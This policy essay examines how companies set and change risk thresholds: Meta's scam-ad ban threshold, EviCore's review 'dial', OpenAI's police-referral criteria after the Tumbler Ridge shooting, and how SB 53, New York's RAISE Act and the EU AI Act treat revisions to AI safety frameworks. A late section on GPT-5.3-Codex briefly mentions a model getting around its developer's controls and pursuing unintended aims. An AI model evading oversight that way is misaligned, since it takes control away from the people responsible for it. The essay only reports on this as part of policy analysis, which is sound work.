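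Meta doesn't appear to have announced any change to the threshold or the cap in 2026, but it has tightened its checks on advertisers in some places. In August it introduced advertiser verification in Poland after a request for a €250 million fine, according to iMagazine's *Wniosek o miliardową karę i nagły zwrot* (2026). Verification in one country can push scams into others. When Taiwan made it compulsory, Meta's software showed the blocked ads more often to users elsewhere. A record of the Polish change that counted only Polish victims could therefore overstate the benefit.

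In April 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) sued Meta in Washington, D.C., accusing it of misleading local users about scam ads. Santa Clara County, California, sued in May, alleging that Meta charges likely scammers a premium and uses "revenue guardrails" to limit enforcement, according to BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), an announcement by one of the county's law firms. The county's complaint cites the documents that Reuters had already reported (Insurance Journal, 2026), so it does not independently confirm either setting.

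In June, Meta asked the Washington court to dismiss the federation's case. Meta's *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) relies partly on Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content. Meta argues that deciding which ads to remove is part of publishing. It accepts the federation's factual allegations only for the purposes of the motion, and does not discuss the 95% threshold or the 0.15% cap. If the court agrees with Meta, it will not need to establish when the company adopted either setting.

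On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess the risk of scam ads properly or take effective measures against it. The Commission's suggested remedies include advertiser verification, easier reporting and better training for reviewers, but they don't mention the ban threshold or a revenue cap. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). If the Commission confirms them, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. Meta had anticipated $1 billion in penalties.

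### EviCore's dial

US health insurers often require doctors to get approval before an expensive test or treatment, a process called prior authorization. Many insurers pay EviCore, which belongs to the insurer Cigna, to decide these requests. Its decisions affect about 100 million people. In 2024 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that an algorithm scores each request on its chance of approval. If the score is high enough, the algorithm approves the request at once. Otherwise, the request goes to EviCore's nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can refuse it.

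Five former employees said EviCore could change how many requests went to review, using a control that some insiders called "the dial". EviCore could increase denials by sending every request that scored below 95% to review, or reduce them by sending only those that scored below 75%.

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 requests, 6,000 score above 95%. Another 2,500 score between 75% and 95%, and reviewers would refuse 13% of those. The other 1,500 score below 75%, and reviewers would refuse half.

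| | Review below 75% | Review below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 8,500 | 6,000 |
| Sent to review | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Refused | 750 | 1,075 |
| Share of reviewed requests refused | 50% | 27% |

Raising the threshold increases refusals by 43%, although the algorithm refuses nobody and the reviewers apply the same standards as before. The reviewers look more lenient because they refuse a smaller share of the requests they see. Another 2,175 patients get their treatment approved only after waiting for a review they would not have needed under the lower threshold.

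The financial incentive favours a high threshold. Under some of its contracts, EviCore pays the claims itself and keeps some or all of what it saves against an agreed budget. A heart catheterization, which checks for blocked arteries, costs about $3,500. Gail Miller, a doctor who used to work for EviCore, said she had to decide at least 15 cases an hour. If a reviewing doctor costs $150 an hour (an assumed figure), each review costs $10 and pays for itself if the chance of refusal is above 10 / 3,500, or about 0.3%. If EviCore considered only money, it would review every catheterization request that scored below 99.7%. This calculation leaves out the patient's wait and the harm from a wrongful refusal.

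The former employees gave several reasons for changing the threshold. Some insurers asked for "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to review. When doctors or employers complained about refusals, an insurer could ask EviCore to be less strict. EviCore also changed the algorithm without its clients' knowledge when the savings were too small to justify its contracts. In those cases, even the affected members' insurer could not have explained the change.

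### EviCore's answer

Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that it uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care and reduce the administrative burden on providers". This is compatible with the former employees' account, because an algorithm that can only approve still causes more refusals when it approves less. Cigna also said that the teams who develop the algorithms and negotiate contracts work separately from the reviewers, to prevent conflicts of interest. That protects the reviewers' judgment of each case, but it doesn't separate the people who promise savings to insurers from those who decide how many cases to review.

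Regulators have said little about the threshold itself. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that arbitrarily changing the number of manual reviews didn't appear to violate any standard, though he doubted that a company paid to reduce claims would review them objectively. Connecticut fined EviCore $16,000 after finding more than 77 violations in 196 files. An examiner who reads individual files can find an improper denial but is unlikely to notice a change in the threshold.

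Little John Cupp's case shows why the missing history matters. EviCore twice refused to approve a heart catheterization for Cupp, a former welder in Ohio. In March 2022 he died of cardiac arrest, a day after the cheaper test his doctor had ordered instead. Three of the four cardiology experts ProPublica consulted thought the catheterization was appropriate. If his request scored between 75% and 95%, EviCore would have approved it without a review under the lower threshold. If it scored below 75%, it would have gone to a reviewer under either setting. Determining whether the threshold setting affected his request requires both his score and the threshold EviCore was using for his insurer at the time.

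### What leaks and former staff can establish

Neither company appears to publish a dated record of changes to its thresholds. Reuters reported Meta's 95% threshold but not when the company adopted it, what it replaced or who approved it. The 75% and 95% figures for EviCore are examples from former employees, and ProPublica did not report which setting applied to a given insurer on a given date.

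The Meta documents are the stronger evidence because employees wrote them for colleagues at the time. Stone in effect confirmed the 0.15% figure by explaining where it came from. This is enough to conclude that a manager was telling staff to work within a revenue limit in early 2025. The documents don't show whether the limit continued after June or which executive set it.

It can be difficult to prove who authorized a change, even from documents written at the time. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut the share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. According to a document from late that year, the team was then "asked to pause" because of a change in strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team, and the share was back at about 16% by mid-2025. Stone said that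 the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts. Reuters could not find out what Zuckerberg had asked for. Whoever wrote the document may have been repeating a manager's account, whereas a signed approval would show who made the decision.

The accounts of five former EviCore employees are good evidence that the company could adjust its threshold, particularly as Cigna doesn't deny this in its published replies, but they are weaker evidence of when it did so. Most of ProPublica's sources were anonymous, so readers can't check which years they worked there or how close they were to the decisions, and former employees can't confirm the current setting. The claim that Aetna and Cigna asked for high-touch plans comes from one former employee. Aetna did not address the claim directly, and Cigna did not respond to questions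 about it.

Outsiders can't reliably infer threshold changes from results either. In Vermont's Medicaid programme, EviCore refused almost 15% of heart imaging requests in one quarter and 6.1% in another. A change of threshold could explain the difference, but so could new medical guidelines or a different mix of patients. At Meta, staff learned which searches Japanese regulators were running in its public ad library, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads they found. Stone pointed out that this also removed the ads from Meta's platforms. But a regulator who saw fewer scams in the library could have wrongly concluded that Meta had become stricter with advertisers in general.

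A lawsuit against Meta may produce better records. Scammers used the likeness of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, in cryptocurrency ads. Forrest sued Meta, and in 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. It has reached discovery, according to American Banker, so each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Forrest's lawyers could ask for every value the ban threshold has had and who approved it, but Meta can hand over that history only if it kept one.

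## OpenAI: the threshold for telling the police about a user

OpenAI's threshold for telling the police about a ChatGPT user is a written test that staff apply to conversations, unlike Meta's and EviCore's thresholds, which were private but numerical. The company has described the test publicly several times since August 2025, in varying words, but doesn't appear to have published it. The test is separate from OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks, which concerns what the company's models can do.

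### From a flagged chat to a police report

OpenAI's post of 28 April 2026, *Our commitment to community safety*, gives the fullest account of the process. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools scan chats for signs of violence. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context and look at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. Staff investigate a limited number of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against "structured criteria". OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

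The detectors' numeric thresholds determine which chats a person reads. Written criteria determine what happens next, and they are stricter for a police report than for a ban. The criteria can change through rewriting, but also when reviewers start to interpret the same words differently, and a log of edits would not show that second kind of change. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a page last updated in May 2026, lists the detection tools but gives no cutoffs and no criteria for a referral.

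Suppose the detectors flag 60% of dangerous users and reviewers refer half of those, so OpenAI reports 30% of dangerous users. More flexible criteria might lead reviewers to refer 80% of the dangerous users they see, which would raise the total to 48%. Rewording the criteria could not raise it above 60%, because reviewers can't refer users whose chats they never see.

A lower detector cutoff would show reviewers more dangerous users, but also many more harmless ones. They may already have too much to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. If that is still true, lowering the cutoff without hiring more reviewers could just lengthen their backlog.

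### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that an automated system detected the account, and that human reviewers then considered both banning it and referring it to the police. The company banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold" for telling the police.

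The detectors had therefore worked, and the outcome depended on the written criteria and how people applied them. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it found the shooter's second account only after her name became public. Banning someone without reporting them can make the danger harder to see, because later evidence of planning may appear under an account that reviewers don't connect with the first.

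### The letter as a change record

After the tragedy, O'Leary wrote to the minister that OpenAI had already changed its referral criteria. Her letter is the main public evidence of the change, but it was not meant as a formal record, and OpenAI may have better records internally.

| Part of a change record | What O'Leary wrote |
|---|---|
| Old criteria | A phrase, "credible and imminent planning", but not the full text |
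| New criteria | More flexible, because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack |
| Date of the change | "Several months ago" |
| Who approved it | No name or position; outside experts helped refine the criteria |
| Expected effect | OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025; no figures |
| Detector thresholds | OpenAI will assess them "periodically"; no values or dates |

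The most important missing detail is the date of the change. "Several months" before 26 February means it came before the shooting, and presumably after the ban in June. If so, OpenAI had already closed the case when it adopted criteria that the account would have met. Using them to review accounts recently banned for violence might have led to a police report before the shooting. The FDA asks device makers a similar question, whether they will rerun earlier patients' data through an updated model. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review.

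Another possibility is that OpenAI changed the criteria again after the shooting, since O'Leary attributes the new answer partly to "continued learnings". If so, the version in force that winter might have missed the account too. A dated list of versions would settle this.

The old wording is also uncertain. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said the company "may refer" a case to the police if it involved "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary described the June test as one of planning, which is different because threats and planning can each occur without the other. By April 2026 the wording was "risk of harm", without "serious physical", and "we notify" had replaced "may refer". Read literally, OpenAI had loosened its test, but the differences could equally come from people paraphrasing an unchanged document.

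The word "imminent" appears in every version. The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so the June reviewers could have been right that nothing was about to happen. If the account would meet the new criteria, either its chats looked more urgent than the reviewers judged, or OpenAI now applies "imminent" more broadly. The company hasn't published a definition of the term.

O'Leary gives no estimate of how many more people OpenAI would report, or how many of them would be harmless. A test that no longer requires a stated target, means and timing will include more people who are venting or writing fiction. The ministers who received the letter could see the benefit of the change in one terrible case, but they had no way to judge the harm it could do to other users.

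### What would happen today

O'Leary's claim that OpenAI would now refer the account to the police is a reconstruction that applies new criteria to an old case. For a credit decision, an investigator can do this by comparing the applicant's score with the old and new cutoffs. With written criteria, someone has to reread the chats and judge them again, and knowing about the attack makes earlier remarks look like warnings.

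OpenAI could test the claim more fairly by removing identifying details from the June 2025 file, mixing it with 99 other accounts it had banned for violence, and giving all 100 to reviewers who didn't know the case. One group would apply the old criteria and another the new. Suppose the first group referred two accounts, neither the shooter's, and the second referred the same two and eight more, including hers. O'Leary's claim would be correct, but the new criteria would also have produced seven extra reports about people who, as far as anyone knows, attacked nobody. If the second group referred 70 accounts, including hers, the claim would still be correct but much less reassuring.

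To run this test, someone outside the company would need the chats and both versions of the criteria. They would also need the reviewers' notes from June 2025 to learn whether the criteria's wording or the reviewers' judgment was at fault. The test would cover only the human stage. O'Leary's claim is about an account that OpenAI has already discovered, so it leaves open whether today's detectors would flag the same chats.

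### Later statements and the first referral count

OpenAI's April post repeats the substance of the letter, including the flexible criteria. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announces that ChatGPT now better recognises risk that builds up over time. This changes how ChatGPT responds but not when OpenAI calls the police.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), posted on 30 October, added consequences that stop short of a police report. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. These measures could change the number of referrals even if the criteria stay the same, for example because a chat that ends early gives reviewers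 less evidence of a plan.

In the October post, OpenAI also reported making "over 200" referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or a little more than two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests or charges. The count therefore can't show what effect the flexible criteria had. If referrals have risen, the cause could be the new wording, a lower detector cutoff, more reviewers or more users.

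OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. The first will cover July to December 2026. The criteria had already changed by February 2026, so readers won't be able to compare figures from before and after the change unless OpenAI adds older data. The company doesn't appear to have published the results of any assessment of its detector thresholds.

OpenAI keeps better public records on related subjects. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026 and received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments. In the previous six months, it received 10 such requests and disclosed data in response to one of them. The counts of government requests don't show how often OpenAI approached the police itself.

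OpenAI's rules for answering such requests have version numbers, and anyone can compare the July 2024 edition (OpenAI, 2024) with its successor, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). Both allow disclosure in an emergency involving "a danger of death or serious physical injury". OpenAI could publish its referral criteria in the same way, perhaps leaving out details that would help people evade them.

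### The privacy case against a lower threshold

People tell ChatGPT things they would tell nobody else. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of the chats. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a police visit may stop talking, or switch to a chatbot that nobody monitors. OpenAI would then lose the chance to calm them down or report them.

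Attackers are also extremely rare. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom will attack someone this year after discussing it in a chat. If the company reports 40 of them and wrongly reports one in every 100,000 other users, the police will receive 5,000 false reports, or 125 for each correct one.

A low threshold can still be justified if the harm is bad enough. If missing a killer is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful report, the formula for the best threshold gives 1 / 1,001, so the company should report anyone with at least about a 0.1% chance of attacking. But this assumes that a report always prevents the attack. If the police can stop only one attack in ten, a correct report is worth a tenth as much, and the threshold rises to 1 / 101, or about 1%. Fewer than 1% of the reports in the example are correct, so on those figures reporting would do more harm than good. It would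 be justified if the police could stop one attack in five. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what the police do with a report, which OpenAI can't control and may never learn.

A wrongful report can harm someone far more than an awkward visit would. OpenAI supported its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots by linking to a news report about a farmer in Brazil. According to Rijo, the man was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in detention and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A referral should include both sides of the conversation, because the replies could show whether he was planning a crime or going along with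 a story.

The dates also imply that he was arrested around 20 June. OpenAI must have made that referral before the third quarter began, so it isn't one of the 200.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has faced similar doubts. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two reports to the police within six weeks, with no published threshold for either. In the first, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The user later told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested or charged him. Neither fact makes the report a mistake, because a company can't confidently tell whether such a message is a joke or a threat, and most people would want it to call the police.

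Users lose some privacy before anyone considers calling the police. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scans chats and may report users, Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were "incensed". Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have since filed a proposed class action. They allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI therefore misled users about their privacy. OpenAI says in its April post that reviewers have limited access to user information and must keep it confidential.

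Lowering the detector cutoff exposes more people's chats to reviewers, who will find nothing in most of them. Loosening the referral criteria affects fewer people, but much more severely, because a police raid, unlike a ban, can't be undone on appeal. At the third quarter's rate, OpenAI would make roughly 800 referrals a year. O'Leary puts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, so even if every report were wrong, only a few users in a million would be affected. On that evidence, more privacy is currently lost to reviewers reading chats than to police referrals, though that could change if OpenAI keeps loosening the criteria.

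### The lawsuits

Survivors, witnesses and victims' families have filed dozens of lawsuits in California accusing OpenAI of negligence for not warning the police. Witnesses filed 30 of them around the start of September 2026. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these suits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

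On 21 September the province said it had filed its own suit in California, which it had announced in July. The suit alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended reporting the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that company leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested this allegation. In a brief statement, OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it would keep working with governments, but it did not address the allegation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. His apology does not show who made the decision.

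The province's allegation and O'Leary's explanation could both be true if reviewers thought the account met the threshold and leaders disagreed. In that case, the leaders' judgment set the threshold in practice, just as underwriters who override a credit cutoff often enough create a different one. Or the leaders may have agreed that the account met the threshold but refused to tell the police for another reason, such as privacy, which would make O'Leary's "we did not identify" misleading. A dated recommendation and a written reason for refusing it would show which happened.

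In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims. The arguments reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) are about where the cases should be heard, not what happened in June 2025. OpenAI says British Columbia's courts are best placed to judge questions about local policing, mental health care, gun laws and schools, and that witnesses and records are there. This is reasonable for much of the evidence. But the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the account. The records of that decision are presumably in the United States too.

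On 3 December, Judge Corley of the federal court for northern California ruled that the shooter's chat logs should become public. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had argued against release, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US law against disclosing electronic communications. Corley found that the company had not shown that the US law applies to ChatGPT, and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. She set the release for 8 December and did not rule on whether OpenAI was negligent.

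It also does little to settle how much privacy other users should have. Corley was weighing the chats of one person, who had died, in cases where ChatGPT's replies are a central issue and the press had already published many of the exchanges. A living user whom OpenAI wrongly suspects has a much stronger claim to privacy.

Corley excluded the conversations about weapons and explosives from the release. That is sensible, but those conversations may be the best evidence of whether the user was planning an attack. Someone who reads only the public logs could therefore conclude that OpenAI's reviewers had less reason for concern than they did.

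British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). It is unclear whether the disputed documents include the referral criteria or the record of who decided against a referral in June 2025.

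## California and EU law on changes to AI risk thresholds

OpenAI changed its test for when to report a user to the police, but didn't publish the full text of either version. California law gives the company less freedom with its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act covers everyday systems, such as software that scores loan applicants or ranks emergency calls, but its rules for these systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

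### The 30-day rule in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon.

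The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose such a risk. SB 53 sets no threshold itself and doesn't require developers' thresholds to be numerical. Most are written descriptions of abilities, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds are still tolerance parameters, because they set how capable a model can become before the developer has to act.

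A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore use a looser rule for a month before anyone outside learns of it. The law doesn't require the developer to name whoever approved the change, estimate its effect or keep the old version online. The law also doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer initially decides whether a change needs explaining.

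The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

Under SB 53, a developer that is about to break one of its own rules can rewrite the rule first. The law does forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The main deterrent is that the developer has to defend the new rule in public.

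The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 30-day rule and also leaves "material modification" undefined. It requires developers' frameworks to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds, whereas California requires them only to describe how the developer "approaches" thresholds. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, and penalties for repeat violations rise to $3 million.

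New York also creates an office to oversee developers, inside the financial regulator that makes banks document their money-laundering thresholds. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it after a material change. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, so a new threshold would not trigger a renewal. Governor Hochul signed the amended act in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

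### What OpenAI's list of changes left out

OpenAI revised its main safety framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. The revision is a good test case for the law because both versions are public and the new one includes OpenAI's own list of changes. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | On OpenAI's list? |
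|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A tracked risk | Handled outside the framework | Yes |
| Safety drills | At least yearly | No longer a priority | Yes |
| Another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, on conditions | Yes |
| Testing fine-tuned models | Test versions tuned for misuse | Given as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release | No |
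| Retesting during training | Includes every doubling of effective compute | No such trigger | No |
| "High" biological threshold | Helps an expert create a novel threat, or a person with basic training create any threat | Helps a person with basic training create a known threat | No |
| Proposing a change to the framework | A written case with evidence for and against | A safety group reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation | No |

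(Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training method.)

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed the fourth item at the time. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, according to Fortune (2025). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on specialised material, which could make it better at a dangerous task. Adler also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

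Adler was right about the omission. The 2023 text committed OpenAI to testing "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". The 2025 text mentions fine-tuning as one way to match the access an attacker is likely to have, for example if OpenAI releases the model's weights. The closest of the 12 items on OpenAI's list is a promise of "more detail" on how it draws out a model's full abilities, which would lead a reader to expect more testing rather than less.

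Adler's wording was slightly too broad, because the duty still applies in some cases. Under the new text, OpenAI may have to retest a model if it starts letting customers fine-tune it.

The narrower rule can change a result even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose OpenAI treats 50% on a biology test as a sign that a model may have reached the High threshold. A model scores 40% as trained and 55% after fine-tuning for misuse. Under the 2023 rule, the second score would have counted. Under the 2025 rule, OpenAI might not run the second test, in which case the model would pass with its score of 40%.

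There is a reasonable case for the change. If OpenAI keeps the weights and doesn't offer fine-tuning, outsiders can't fine-tune the model, so the 55% version would exist only in OpenAI's laboratory unless somebody stole the weights. The new text also requires tests on a version that almost never refuses a request. OpenAI could have explained this briefly, but its stated reasons for the whole revision were more general: stronger models need more planning, faster releases need tests that can keep up, other developers can learn from its approach, and it had gained experience. The need for faster testing might explain the change to fine-tuning, but OpenAI didn't connect the two.

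OpenAI introduced its list of changes with the words "key changes include", so it did not claim the list was complete. Had SB 53 applied, OpenAI would have had to justify any material modification. Changing which tests decide whether a model is dangerous should count as material, and so should narrowing the definition of the High threshold. A company that disagreed could publish the same list today and argue that the omitted changes were technical details.

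The 2023 framework required any team proposing an amendment to set out the evidence against its own proposal, but the 2025 version dropped this rule. That evidence would be valuable in a change record, because people who want a new threshold seldom volunteer reasons to keep the old one. Under the 2025 version, proposals still go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

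### A stricter threshold and its effect in 2026

OpenAI also made one threshold easier to reach without putting the change on the list. In 2023 a model would reach Critical, the highest level, for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025 OpenAI changed the scope to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

The new wording mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical. The paper said Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, which closely follows the 2025 definition. Under the 2023 wording, someone at OpenAI could have argued that "many" fell short of "all". Astra might still have qualified under a second criterion, which OpenAI left unchanged, for models that can carry out novel attacks given only a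 high-level goal.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 18 August, reports that the company determined on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI had paused much of the work on Astra but let some training and testing continue under stricter security. Whether this complied with the framework depends on when OpenAI specified the safeguards and whether they were adequate. The post describes them but doesn't include a dated version of the standard.

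OpenAI also promised in August to revise its Preparedness Framework. SB 53 may not require it to publish a justification for the revision, because OpenAI has had a second framework since May 2026.

### The framework that the law covers

OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. The document is also the public summary of the company's safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

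OpenAI's use of two documents is understandable, because a single document would have to include two different definitions of severe harm. The Preparedness Framework defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the Governance Framework uses similar figures.

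But the 30-day rule applies to the framework that the developer publishes under the law. If OpenAI dropped a test that appears in the Preparedness Framework but not in the Governance Framework, it could argue that it had modified nothing the law covers. The Governance Framework is also less specific about consequences. It sorts models into three tiers for each of three kinds of risk, but instead of naming safeguards for each tier, it commits OpenAI to "appropriate" safeguards that bring the risk to an acceptable level. A regulator would find that commitment harder to enforce than a rule naming the safeguards for a High model.

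The Governance Framework goes beyond what the statute requires in one respect, by listing who may propose an update, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness. The legal department oversees the process, and two boards or their committees see material updates "for oversight". OpenAI commits to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days. The "Update and approval process" section doesn't identify anyone with the authority to refuse an update.

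The EU's code, which developers can choose to sign, goes a little further than SB 53. A signatory's changelog should include the version number and date of each change and explain how and why the developer made it. An investigator could then at least match a model's release to the version in force.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets safety levels for the company's models, each with its own security standard. In version 2.1, from March 2025, the third level's standard required protecting model weights against most attackers, including Anthropic's own employees, but made an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, widened the exception to insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. Sophisticated insiders included employees who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or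 who could request more access.

Anthropic's list of changes included this one, so it was more complete than OpenAI's. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put the third level's protections into effect for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that the company had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. He also doubted that the change was minor, because outsiders didn't know how many employees were in the excluded group.

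A good justification would have given the number of employees who could reach those systems. If 20 could, Anthropic had accepted a small and fairly manageable risk, but if 500 could, it had given up much of its protection against insiders. SB 53 would require Anthropic to justify a change like this if it were material and appeared in the framework the law covers, but would not require the justification to include the number.

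Version 3.0, from February 2026, went much further by dropping Anthropic's commitment to pause alone. Earlier versions had committed the company to holding back a model if its safeguards weren't ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

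Anthropic explained this openly, and its argument is serious. But any developer could use the same argument to loosen any threshold, since a competitor will nearly always be willing to continue. SB 53 doesn't require a regulator to assess whether a justification is good. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so a change to its better-known policy doesn't automatically trigger the 30-day rule.

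### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 concerned how to read a threshold rule, not a change to one. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to apply the safeguards that its own framework required against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act alone for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could.

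The April 2025 text gives each side some support. In the table of thresholds, the safeguards column for a High cybersecurity model lists protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention long periods of autonomy, which favours Midas. But the neighbouring risk column says that such a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If that phrase explains why the safeguard exists, OpenAI's reading makes sense.

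OpenAI could settle the matter for future models by rewriting the line. It might call the change a clarification, which would need no justification, while Midas would presumably call it a material loosening. A note written in April 2025 explaining why OpenAI required the safeguard would be the best evidence of who was right. California's attorney general doesn't appear to have announced any action.

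### Logs and documents under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The high-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment, some police and immigration tools, and the ranking of emergency calls. The list excludes systems that detect financial fraud and doesn't mention ordinary content moderation. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it.

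Amendments in 2026 delayed these rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must cover events that help identify risks or a "substantial modification", and events that help the provider and deployer monitor the system. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. By comparison, US lenders must keep a consumer's application for 25 months.

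The EU AI Act doesn't specify that a threshold change is an event that the system must log. The best reading is that the system should log it, since a new threshold can create a risk or amount to a substantial modification. But a provider could log individual decisions in detail and argue that this satisfies the Act.

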